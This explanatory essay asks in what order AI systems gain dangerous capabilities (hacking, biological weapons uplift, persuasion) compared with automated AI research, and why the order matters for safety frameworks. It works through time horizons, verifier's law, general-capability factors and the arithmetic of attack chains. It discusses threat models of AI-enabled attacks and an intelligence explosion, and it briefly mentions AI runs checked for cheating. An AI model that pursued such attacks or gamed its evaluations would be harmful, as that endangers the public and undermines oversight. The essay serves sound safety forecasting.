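# Which dangerous AI capabilities arrive before automated AI research, and why the order matters

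## What does it mean for one AI capability to arrive before another?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, which are computer programs that companies train on enormous amounts of text and code. A single model can write software, answer questions about biology, argue about politics and operate a computer. But it can far outdo a human professional at one task and fail at another that looks no harder. Researchers often call this uneven skill "jaggedness".

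A dangerous capability is a skill that could cause or enable large-scale harm, either because people misuse it or because an AI system uses it against its operators' wishes. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, sorted nearly all earlier proposals about which capabilities to guard against into a few domains, including hacking, biological weapons, persuasion and AI research itself. An AI system skilled at hacking could break into the computers that run hospitals, banks or power grids, for theft, spying or sabotage. One that could guide an amateur through making and releasing a pathogen could help a handful of people start an epidemic. One that persuades more cheaply than professional campaigners could let governments or fraudsters sway elections and cheat very large numbers of people.

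AI research automation means AI systems designing, running and judging the experiments and code that produce better AI systems. It does no harm by itself, but it could speed up AI progress in general and so bring destructive capabilities sooner, along with the benefits (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*). In the extreme case, which forecasters call an intelligence explosion, AI systems doing AI research would compress years of advances into months or less. Which dangerous capabilities do AI systems reach before they automate AI research, and how does the order affect safety and security?

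### The ladder of AI research automation

Chan and colleagues divide the work of building a better model into four stages: coming up with research ideas and choosing among them, designing experiments (largely writing and debugging code, and gathering data), running the experiments across many machines while watching for failures, and analysing the results. AI can take over one stage while people keep doing the others. Epoch AI, a research group, listed over sixty narrower tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. Automation therefore comes in degrees, and a ladder with five rungs is a convenient way to track them.

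1. Assistance: researchers do the work and use AI as a tool, to draft code or suggest a hypothesis.
2. Delegation of well-specified tasks: a researcher writes down what she wants, an AI agent (a system that acts over many steps, using tools such as a command line) does it alone, and she checks the result.
3. AI that replaces a company's programmers: the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, call this milestone the Automated Coder.
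4. AI that replaces its best researchers: the company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, call this the Superhuman AI Researcher.
5. Research with no human involvement: people contribute nothing, and the company loses little or nothing by leaving them out.

The Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher are both defined by a choice a company would make, rather than by a test score. These definitions account for all the practical difficulties of real work, which tests tend to leave out. But no company is likely to run an experiment to find out what it would choose, so outsiders have to infer the answer from surveys, spending and speed.

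The top rung needs the most careful definition. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at the testing organisation METR, distinguishes three milestones on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Adequacy is the first point at which research would continue, however slowly, without any people. At parity, removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing the people. At supremacy, removing the people would speed progress up, as it already would in chess, where a human partner makes the computer play worse. These milestones could be years apart. Adequacy could also pass unnoticed, since nobody would hand research over to AI systems that could only just manage it. AI systems could therefore do poor research on their own long before they replaced anyone's best researchers, which is why the fifth rung includes the condition that the company loses little. Cotra defines "full automation" as a slowdown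 of less than 25% after the leading company fires its whole technical staff. She admits the number is arbitrary and warns that, for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the forecast.

Companies have clearly started to automate AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), described AI as an increasingly integral part of the research pipeline at leading companies. But when METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in September 2026, it thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research.

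### Four bars for arrival

The other capabilities have no ladder, but defining them raises the same problems. An arrival bar is the standard someone uses to decide whether a capability has arrived, and four are in common use.

The easiest definition to apply is that a capability arrives when a model passes a fixed score on a set of tasks. For expert parity, that score is whatever human specialists achieve, which can be lower than the term suggests. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave PhD-level specialists a set of hard, open-ended biology questions, and their baseline score was 38%. Models passed that score in early 2024, but matching experts on those questions is a narrower achievement than matching them at biology.

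A real-world effect is a change that someone can observe outside the test, such as a rise in break-ins, an outbreak, a shift in votes or, for AI research, faster progress at a company. The think tank CSIS uses a similar threshold in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, which counts an impressive skill as a dangerous capability once it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. Wide availability means that almost anyone can get access to the skill. This usually happens through an open-weight model, which people can download and run on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor its use. In late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that such models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

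The order in which two capabilities arrive can depend on whether arrival means matching experts or having a real-world effect, and both orderings are correct. Suppose an AI system matches expert engravers at designing counterfeit banknotes in March and expert forgers at faking company invoices in September. Counterfeiting arrives six months earlier by expert parity. But a counterfeiter also needs special paper, inks, a press and people willing to spend the notes, so the first losses appear two years later. A forged invoice needs only an email account, and firms start paying the fakes in October. Invoice fraud therefore arrives more than a year earlier by real-world effect.

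AI models can match experts on a test before they have large effects in the world. OpenAI worked with hundreds of experts to build GDPval, a test made of realistic tasks from many occupations. Epoch AI notes that models reached parity with industry professionals on it shortly after its release, while the economic effects of AI remained muted. A skill that is cheap to use can also have large effects before it matches any expert. For example, a swindler who sends a million mediocre letters may do more harm than one who writes a single brilliant one.

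The order in which capabilities arrive should be judged by the same bar for each. If hacking is measured at expert parity on a test and AI research at the "no human involvement" rung, hacking will come first, but mostly because the bars differ.

### How a time horizon is calculated

Much of the evidence about AI's progress in software and research is reported as time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a human expert needs for the task. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with a running record of results.

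METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt self-contained tasks that a computer can score. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, which gives very slow times less weight than an ordinary average does. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.

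Next the AI system attempts each task six times, and METR's staff check suspicious runs for cheating. Short tasks mostly succeed and long ones mostly fail. Through these results METR fits a logistic curve, a smooth slope from near-certain success down to near-certain failure. One way to write it is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human expert, p(t) is the AI's chance of success, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p(t) equals one half.

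An invented model with h at ten hours and β at 0.86 has about a 23% chance of success on a forty-hour task and an 80% chance on a two-hour task, so its 80% time horizon is two hours. That gap is typical, since the 2025 paper found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% ones. The two horizons are not independent evidence, because both come from one curve with only two adjustable numbers. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) explains that improvement on very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon by flattening the whole curve. The curve is of very little use at more extreme success rates. The invented model's 99% horizon would be about three minutes, but METR estimates that measuring such a figure properly would take around 300 highly varied tasks in every band of length.

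A ten-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks would take a person, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. The success rate is an average across tasks, so the AI's chances on any one task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project, and an experienced employee would be quicker. Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, so a manager cannot hand over every task shorter than the horizon.

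Estimates of a model's time horizon have wide margins of error. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval is so wide because few of the tasks were long enough to challenge the model. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) responded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* with an updated set of tasks, some of them far longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The long-run trend is more reliable than any single estimate. From 2019 to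 2025 the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, and the trend spans several orders of magnitude, so an error of a factor of two for one model barely changes it.

Two limits matter most when comparing capabilities. First, horizons differ enormously between fields. METR found them similar for mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the AI must operate a computer by looking at the screen. Second, the method suits biology and persuasion less well than hacking, to which the UK AI Security Institute has applied it using experts' estimates of task length. Much of the difficulty in biology and persuasion lies in laboratory work or in winning an audience, and a computer cannot score either in the way it scores code.

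The other limit is that ordinary work is messier than a test. The commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own internal work, and found the METR-style horizons were 33 and 41 times longer. The ratios are rough because Naam derived those horizons from a different index of AI ability, but their direction agrees with METR's finding that AI does worse on messier tasks. The gap between tests and ordinary work also makes horizons hard to place on the ladder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say they do not know what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

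### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

AI companies have to decide for themselves what counts as having a capability, because some of their safety commitments depend on it. In a safety framework, a developer commits in advance to extra safeguards if its models become able to do certain things. Karnofsky calls this an if-then commitment. If a model has some capability, the company must have particular protections in place, delaying release or further development if necessary until it does. The level of skill that triggers this duty is a capability threshold. The protections might include guarding the model's weights (the numbers anyone would need to run a copy) against theft, or stopping users from coaxing harmful help out of the model. In late 2024, for example, one of Google's thresholds was a model that could significantly enable a non-expert to develop known biological threats.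 That threshold is based on uplift, meaning how much better or faster people do something with AI help than without it. Anthropic has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Cotra's judgement that Anthropic appears to have crossed it already. It is hard to establish that a threshold has been crossed, because the tests companies used when Karnofsky wrote were far easier than the thresholds themselves. A model that failed them was probably safe, but one that passed might or might not be dangerous. The thresholds also measure different things, such as an amateur's uplift in biology and a company's pace in AI research, so the order in which a model crosses them depends partly on where the company chose to set each one.

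## Which tasks does AI master first, and why?

AI systems usually master a task early if a computer can check the result easily and reliably. It also helps if the task is short and fully digital, models have plenty of examples to learn from, failed attempts do no harm, and developers invest in it. Hacking has nearly all of these features and AI research has many of them, while persuasion and laboratory biology lack several. This suggests a rough order for the dangerous capabilities. But there is also evidence that AI skills mostly improve together. If so, the order depends more on how skilled AI must be before each capability counts as having arrived.

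### Mathematics and freelance work

A result from November 2026 illustrates how much checking matters. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had discovered with Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument, instead of publishing an ordinary paper. The proof ran to 17 million lines, probably more than all the Lean code ever written by people.

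Nobody could read that in a day, but it could be checked without being read. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written programs checked it. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Understanding the proof took longer. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that his own machine checks finished without errors on 21 November. But his 265-page guide to the argument was still a draft on 22 November, and it relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

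Freelance work has no automatic checker like Lean, which verifies mathematical proofs. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% for that model, so in November 2026 one of the strongest models available still fell short of professional quality on most of the projects.

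The two results measure different things, since the proof was the best product of a long effort guided by an expert, while the index is a success rate across ordinary jobs. But part of the gap comes from how the work is checked. A mathematician can throw away a thousand failed proofs and publish the one that passes, but a client who orders a logo sees whatever the freelancer delivers. AI is also catching up quickly on freelance work. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index was new, and Anthropic's previous Fable model scored 17.9%.

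### What makes a task early or late

Easy checking matters so much because of how companies now train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. AI progress used to rely heavily on internet text and expert demonstrations. But Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on models learning from their own scored attempts.

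The AI researcher Jason Wei generalized this observation in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposing that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. In this sense, a task is easy to verify when everyone agrees on what a good solution is and a computer can check solutions in seconds, many at once. The check should also track real quality closely and, ideally, rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. A new diet fails most of these conditions. Anyone can propose one in a moment, but finding out whether it makes people healthier would take years.

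Checking also helps after training. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts. With a reliable automatic checker, it can make 500 independent attempts, and the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. Without a checker, nobody knows which of the 500 answers to use. Google's AlphaEvolve uses a clever version of this guess-and-check approach on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven smaller ones.

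Wei's main evidence for the rule is that most AI benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Wei acknowledges, benchmarks that are hard to score have trouble becoming popular, so few benchmarks could have shown the rule to be wrong. Developers can also make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or a thorough set of software tests in advance.

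Data matters most for tasks whose results are hard to check. If a program can score attempts at a task, a model can generate its own training data. Otherwise it has to learn from what people have written or recorded. Chan and colleagues warn that from 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. Human demonstrations also become less useful once a model is better than the people giving them.

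AI also needs fast, harmless retries to master a task early. A self-driving car's crash is easy to recognise, but no company can let its cars crash ten thousand times to learn. By contrast, a software developer can reset a program to the same starting point in seconds and run thousands of copies. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that the time horizon doubled about every three months on a mathematics contest and about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. The harm caused by real-world mistakes is probably one reason for the difference, though the comparison cannot isolate its effect.

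Long tasks are hard because errors accumulate. If an AI system gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes a hundred-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. Long tasks also make training harder, since a week-long attempt may produce a single score at the end, with little indication of which step went wrong. But difficulty depends on how many steps rely on one another, which can be few even in a long task. METR found that the accuracy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in answering questions about videos fell only from 82% for videos under two minutes to 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. A question about a long video may need no more reasoning than a question about a short one.

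Digital work suits AI because a model can do it without waiting for materials, equipment or physical help from a person. But in 2025 AI systems were still poor at some digital tasks, such as operating a computer by looking at its screen. OSWorld, a benchmark for this skill, traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. Developers have since corrected much of this weakness, and Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 89% on part of a newer version of the test.

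The order also depends on what developers choose to work on. Paleka (2025) argues in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* that every company serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate one job, AI research, and pursues other skills mainly to raise or earn money. On this view, AI research should be automated fairly steadily, because companies exploit each easy gain as soon as it appears. Other occupations would change less at first, then suddenly once companies turned to them.

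These features tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which matters most. Programming has all of them, so AI's early success at programming supports every explanation equally well. Investment also affects the other features, since companies build tests and collect data for the skills they want.

### Applying the features to dangerous capabilities

The table shows how each feature applies to the four capabilities. The entries are rough judgements about each activity as a whole, from planning to the final result.

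| Feature | Hacking | AI research | Persuasion | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | Usually quick: a break-in works or it fails | Quick for code and small experiments, slow for research directions | Slow and noisy, because opinions are hard to measure | Quick for some written answers, slow for experiments |
| Data | Plenty of public code and known flaws | Public papers and code, plus companies' own records | Plenty of text, but few records of what changed people's minds | Many papers, but few records of hands-on technique |
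| Retries | Cheap on a copy of the target, risky on the real one | Cheap for small experiments, expensive for large training runs | Cheap online, but a real election happens once | Slow, costly and sometimes dangerous |
| Length | Minutes to weeks | Hours to months | Minutes for a conversation, months for a campaign | Minutes for a question, months for a project |
| Digital work | Almost entirely | Almost entirely | Mostly, but it needs an audience | Only the planning and analysis |
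| Investment | Heavy, partly through work on coding | Very heavy | Mostly indirect | Substantial, largely for medicine and science |

If a capability arrives when AI can do the whole job as well as an expert, these features suggest that hacking will come first, then AI research, persuasion and biology. CSIS expects hacking to lead for similar reasons, namely that attackers work entirely online and AI training favours skills that are easy to validate. A propagandist still needs an audience, and someone making a pathogen still needs materials and a laboratory.

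Hacking's place ahead of biology is fairly secure, because hacking has an advantage on nearly every row. The positions of AI research and persuasion are less certain, because each combines easy and difficult parts. An AI system may write a convincing message long before it can run a successful political campaign, and write the code for an experiment long before it can choose a research programme.

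The features predict the order of individual tasks better than the order of whole fields. The UK AI Security Institute found that models passed its expert baseline on biology questions in 2024, but it first tested a model that could complete expert-level hacking tasks in 2025. This seems to contradict the prediction for whole fields, but the features explain it well at the level of tasks. Answering a written biology question is a short, digital task with many textbooks and papers to learn from, while breaking into a system takes a chain of steps that all have to work. An actual attack combines many tasks.

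### Why AI research may be unusually easy to automate

Chan and colleagues go further than the table and argue that AI research may well be automated before most other work. The group includes senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks. They give four reasons:

- The work is mainly digital.
- It has many clear measures of success.
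- A company that automated it would gain a major advantage over its competitors.
- AI companies have better data on their own work, and understand it better, than they do for any other industry.

The argument depends heavily on fast feedback. An AI agent can change a piece of training code, run it, see the result and keep the changes that speed up its own progress. Chan and colleagues contrast this with biology, where advances may depend on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback from the real world. Companies can also collect unusual training data from their staff. Paleka points out that researchers do much of their work at a keyboard, so a company could record their actions and train models to imitate them.

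But some research work is much harder to score. Paleka singles out taste and the ability to come up with good ideas. To learn which ideas are good, a model needs results, which are scarce and arrive long after the idea. An experiment on a small model may take hours, but Chan and colleagues note that a full training run can last three months or more, and an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one. A company that completes a few such runs each year gets very few results that could teach a human or an AI judgement.

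Companies may not have to solve this problem before AI research speeds up. Paleka lists tasks that take up researchers' time and have clear rewards, such as turning instructions into code, finding bugs and flagging experiments that go wrong. Automating these would let human researchers test their ideas sooner. Taste may also be within reach. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. But they also report that OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

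On balance, the argument that AI research will be automated earlier than most other work is strong for the lower levels of automation, where AI does well-specified tasks. It is weaker for the top levels, where AI has to replace the judgement of the best researchers. Even if the argument is right, AI may still master hacking first, because hacking shares almost all of the same advantages. Chan and colleagues themselves suggest that AI could become superhuman at hacking and mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in general.

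### Comparative advantage

AI may first become dangerous in areas other than the ones it is best at. Economists' distinction between absolute and comparative advantage shows why. Someone has an absolute advantage at a task if they do it better or more cheaply than someone else, and a comparative advantage if they give up less other work to do it.

Suppose that in one hour a person can find 1 software flaw or design 2 experiments, while an AI system can find 10 flaws or design 4 experiments. The AI has an absolute advantage in both tasks. But to design one experiment, the AI gives up finding 2.5 flaws, while the person gives up finding only half a flaw. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in designing experiments, and the AI has one in finding flaws.

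Now suppose each works an eight-hour day and splits it equally between the two jobs. Together they find 44 flaws and design 24 experiments. If the person instead designs experiments all day, they design 16. The AI can then design the other 8 in two hours and spend the remaining six finding 60 flaws. The company gets the same number of experiments and finds 16 more flaws, so it has a good reason to leave most of the experiments to the person, even though the AI designs them twice as fast.

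This result depends on the AI's time being scarce. If the company can cheaply run another copy, it may use AI for both flaws and experiments instead of choosing between them. Some scarcity is realistic, because running AI uses computing power that companies also need for training and for serving customers. The degree of scarcity will change as computing power becomes cheaper or demand for it grows.

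Comparative advantage therefore predicts who does which work, but not how dangerous an AI system is, which depends on its absolute skill, what it costs to run and how good the defences are. In this example people still design most of the experiments, but the AI could double the speed of research if the company assigned it to that job. An outsider who saw only the division of labour might wrongly conclude that AI was not yet good enough at research. The opposite mistake is also possible, because an AI system could be much better at hacking than at anything else and still be too weak to break into a well-protected network. An AI that finds one flaw an hour could also do much more damage than one that finds ten, if nobody repairs the first AI's flaws and defenders repair all of the second's before anyone exploits them.

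### Do all AI skills rise together?

The task features suggest that AI improves at different skills at different times. A rival view is that models have something like general ability, which raises all their skills at once. Researchers test this by collecting many models' scores on many benchmarks. They then look for the single underlying factor, roughly a weighted average of the scores, that explains the most variation between models. If skills were unrelated, no single factor would explain much.

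A single factor explains much of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that it captured about half of the variation in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one scale. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the share at almost 70%, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts it at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Separately, Epoch AI ranked models on each benchmark and measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means perfect agreement. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank in other categories almost as well as in the same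 category.

Some of this agreement may reflect time. Newer AI models are better at nearly everything, so their scores on different tasks would rise together even if the underlying abilities were unrelated. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined this with twelve benchmarks and 96 model configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting. The main factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and it closely tracked release dates. After Zhu adjusted every score for the model's release date, the share fell to 59.6%. The size of that fall is very uncertain, and its margin of error includes zero. Adjusting for date also removes real progress along with any coincidence, because newer models really are better.

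Zhu also tested whether one factor was enough to predict scores on benchmarks left out of the calculation. For four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, a simple average of a model's other scores explained 77% of the variation, while three factors explained 81%. The improvement disappeared with a different family of prediction methods. Something beyond general ability seems to matter, but its effect on these benchmarks is small.

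Epoch AI found a weak second factor of its own, which it called "Claudiness". Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest were all versions of Claude. Epoch AI uses this finding to distinguish two explanations of the general factor. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate, but companies work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

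If the contingent explanation is right, the order of capabilities depends partly on what companies decide to build, so it could change if their priorities did. Claudiness is modest evidence for this explanation, since it matches Anthropic's emphasis on coding agents. Epoch AI considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence. A recent table from Anthropic also supports this explanation. In it, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Opus 5.5 by 65.5% to 62.3% on FrontierSWE, a coding benchmark, but loses by 52.0% to 61.2% on AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work.

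Even with a very strong general factor, capabilities can arrive at different times. A correlation between two benchmarks shows that the same models do well on both, but not how those models compare with people. The best model at hacking could also be the best at planning laboratory work, yet be far above human experts at one and below them at the other. If one factor dominates, the order in which capabilities arrive depends on the level of that factor each one requires. The Epoch Capabilities Index illustrates this by linking each position on its scale to an expected score on every benchmark.

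Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best model's index rises by 15 points a year, that expert-level hacking requires an index of 160, and that the Automated Coder, which can replace a company's programmers, requires 170. Hacking then arrives eight months before the Automated Coder. If we instead count AI research as automated once AI merely assists researchers, and that requires only 140, then it arrives sixteen months before hacking. The order reverses because we changed the definition, while the models and their rate of improvement stayed the same.

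METR's comparison of fields allows a more direct test of whether skills improve at different speeds. It estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks and data on Tesla's self-driving software. In mid-2025, the horizons for software, mathematics and science questions were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. The horizons for operating a computer were about 50 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. That gap is between five and six doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind. This fits the view that fields differ mostly in their starting points.

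Self-driving fits the pattern less well. A horizon that doubles every 20 months grows eightfold in five years, while one that doubles every four months grows more than 30,000-fold. If such differences in speed last, they can matter far more than differences in starting point. METR's evidence is also noisy and mainly covers fields in which AI is relatively strong. METR did not test dangerous capabilities, but listed doing so as a possible next step.

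The general factor probably predicts progress in hacking and the engineering side of AI research better than progress in biology or persuasion. Hacking and research engineering both depend on code and fast feedback, so they are likely to improve at similar speeds, and which arrives first will depend largely on how much ability each requires. Zhu's twelve benchmarks include no test of persuasion or hands-on laboratory technique. Slow feedback from people and living cells may reduce the rate of improvement in those areas, as slow feedback seems to have done for self-driving cars.

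## How do skills at single tasks add up to a dangerous capability?

Breaking into a bank's network, causing an epidemic, swinging an election and building a better AI model each take many skills. How those skills combine matters as much as how good an AI system is at each one. Some tasks allow a hundred attempts and need only one to succeed, while others have a hundred steps and fail if any one of them goes wrong. So the same system can be good enough to do serious harm in one field and nearly useless in another.

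### Chains in which every step must succeed

If a task has n steps and all of them must succeed, the chance of completing it is the product of the chances at each step:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

For example, if a task has ten steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 35% of the time (0.9^10). Improving the weakest step helps most. If nine steps each succeed 99% of the time and the tenth only 20% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 18% of the time. Perfecting the nine strong steps would raise that to 20%, while getting the weak one to 90% would raise it to 82%.

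*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that once an AI system is fairly reliable at every step, small gains in reliability let it finish much longer tasks. Going from 99% to 99.5% per step doubles the number of steps it has an even chance of completing in a row, although half a percentage point would hardly show up on a test of single steps.

Real tasks follow this arithmetic only roughly. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that every minute of a task, measured in human working time, carries the same risk of failure. An agent's 80% time horizon would then be about a third of its 50% horizon, but METR measured closer to a fifth. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that time-horizon curves cannot establish whether the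 risk falls within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant risk, can produce the same curve as falling risk.

Zhao also ran four experiments on two open models. When the models had to complete twice as many steps, they became less accurate even on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Much of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt. A long chain can therefore be harder than separate tests of its steps suggest, though it can also be easier because models sometimes notice and correct their own mistakes.

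### Repeated attempts of which one must succeed

If one success in n attempts is enough, and the attempts are independent, the chance of success is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For example, a model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt has a 1 − 0.95^100, or over 99%, chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. It would look unimpressive on a test, but if it can easily try many times, it will almost certainly succeed eventually.

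Independence is a strong assumption. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the formula gives only an upper limit when some problems are harder than others. Suppose the 5% is an average over computer networks, and each attempt has a 10% chance of success on half of them and no chance on the other half. A hundred attempts on a randomly chosen network then have only about a 50% chance of at least one success. If attempts always succeed on 5% of networks and never on the rest, a hundred attempts on one network are no more likely to produce a success than a single attempt.

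AI agents' results do cluster in this way. Nguyen and Fithian, whose figures Zhao cites, found that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the agent either always succeeded or always failed at the task. If the runs had been independent, that figure would have been about 60%. But an attacker who doesn't mind which network they break into can avoid the problem by trying a hundred networks once each and getting into the five weak ones.

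More attempts can also make up for a weaker model. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that a weaker model needed roughly the same multiple of the attempts made by a stronger model in its family, whatever share of the problems they had to solve. Repeated attempts only help if someone can recognise a success, but an intruder can do that easily.

Retries can also make a chain more likely to succeed, if someone can check each step before starting the next. If each of the ten steps again has a 90% chance of success per try, but now allows up to three tries, each step succeeds 99.9% of the time and the whole chain 99% of the time. Without checks between steps, three attempts at the whole chain would produce at least one success only 72% of the time.

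### Speed limited by the slowest part

For AI research, the question is often how much faster the work goes. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of working time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Suppose AI speeds up 90% of a ten-day job tenfold. Nine days shrink to 0.9 and the remaining day is unchanged, so the job takes 1.9 days, which is about 5.3 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the job would still take one day, so it could be at most ten times faster.

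The law assumes a fixed amount of work, but people do more of a task when it becomes easier, including work they would otherwise have skipped. In a July note about Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) raises the possibility that AI speeds people up more than twentyfold on low-stakes code that is only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. The amount of code written would then overstate the gain in research.

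Economists call the slow parts "weak links". The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that people have access to 100 million times more transistors than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, write total output as:

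Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Yᵢ is the output of task i, and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and the scarcest task limits total output. Amdahl's law is the special case where σ is one half. In that case, with ten equal tasks, making nine of them ten times more productive raises total output 5.3 times, as before. If the tasks are worse substitutes, with σ at one third, the same improvement raises it only 3 times.

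Jones and Tonetti fitted a model of this kind to the American economy. When they assumed that AI would continue past patterns of automation, growth reached only 2.5% a year by 2075. When they assumed that the whole economy would automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth exploded, but only around 2060, after machines had taken over the last weak links. These figures are preliminary and depend on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks firms automated and when. They also cover the whole economy, including physical work, so we can infer little from them about how quickly machines could take over the weak links in a mostly digital activity such as AI research.

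Jones argues that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks, because damaging one link in a chain can do great harm. One of his examples is someone using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system. An attacker needs only one way in, so each extra entry point raises the chance of success. Suppose a company has fifty entry points, each of which holds against a determined attack 99% of the time. If they fail independently, an attacker who tries all fifty will get in about 39% of the time.

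### Where the four capabilities fit

In much hacking, the attacker can fail many times and keep trying. A program can search large amounts of code for flaws, or try many organisations, and lose little with each failure. But to attack a well-defended network, an intruder must get in, gain wider access, stay hidden and reach something worth stealing or breaking, and failure at any step can end the attack. Failed attempts can also alert the defenders. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success and a 10% chance of getting the attacker caught and shut out for good. The attacker then has at most a one in three chance of ever succeeding, however many attempts he is prepared to make. AI may therefore threaten the many poorly defended organisations well before it threatens the best-defended ones.

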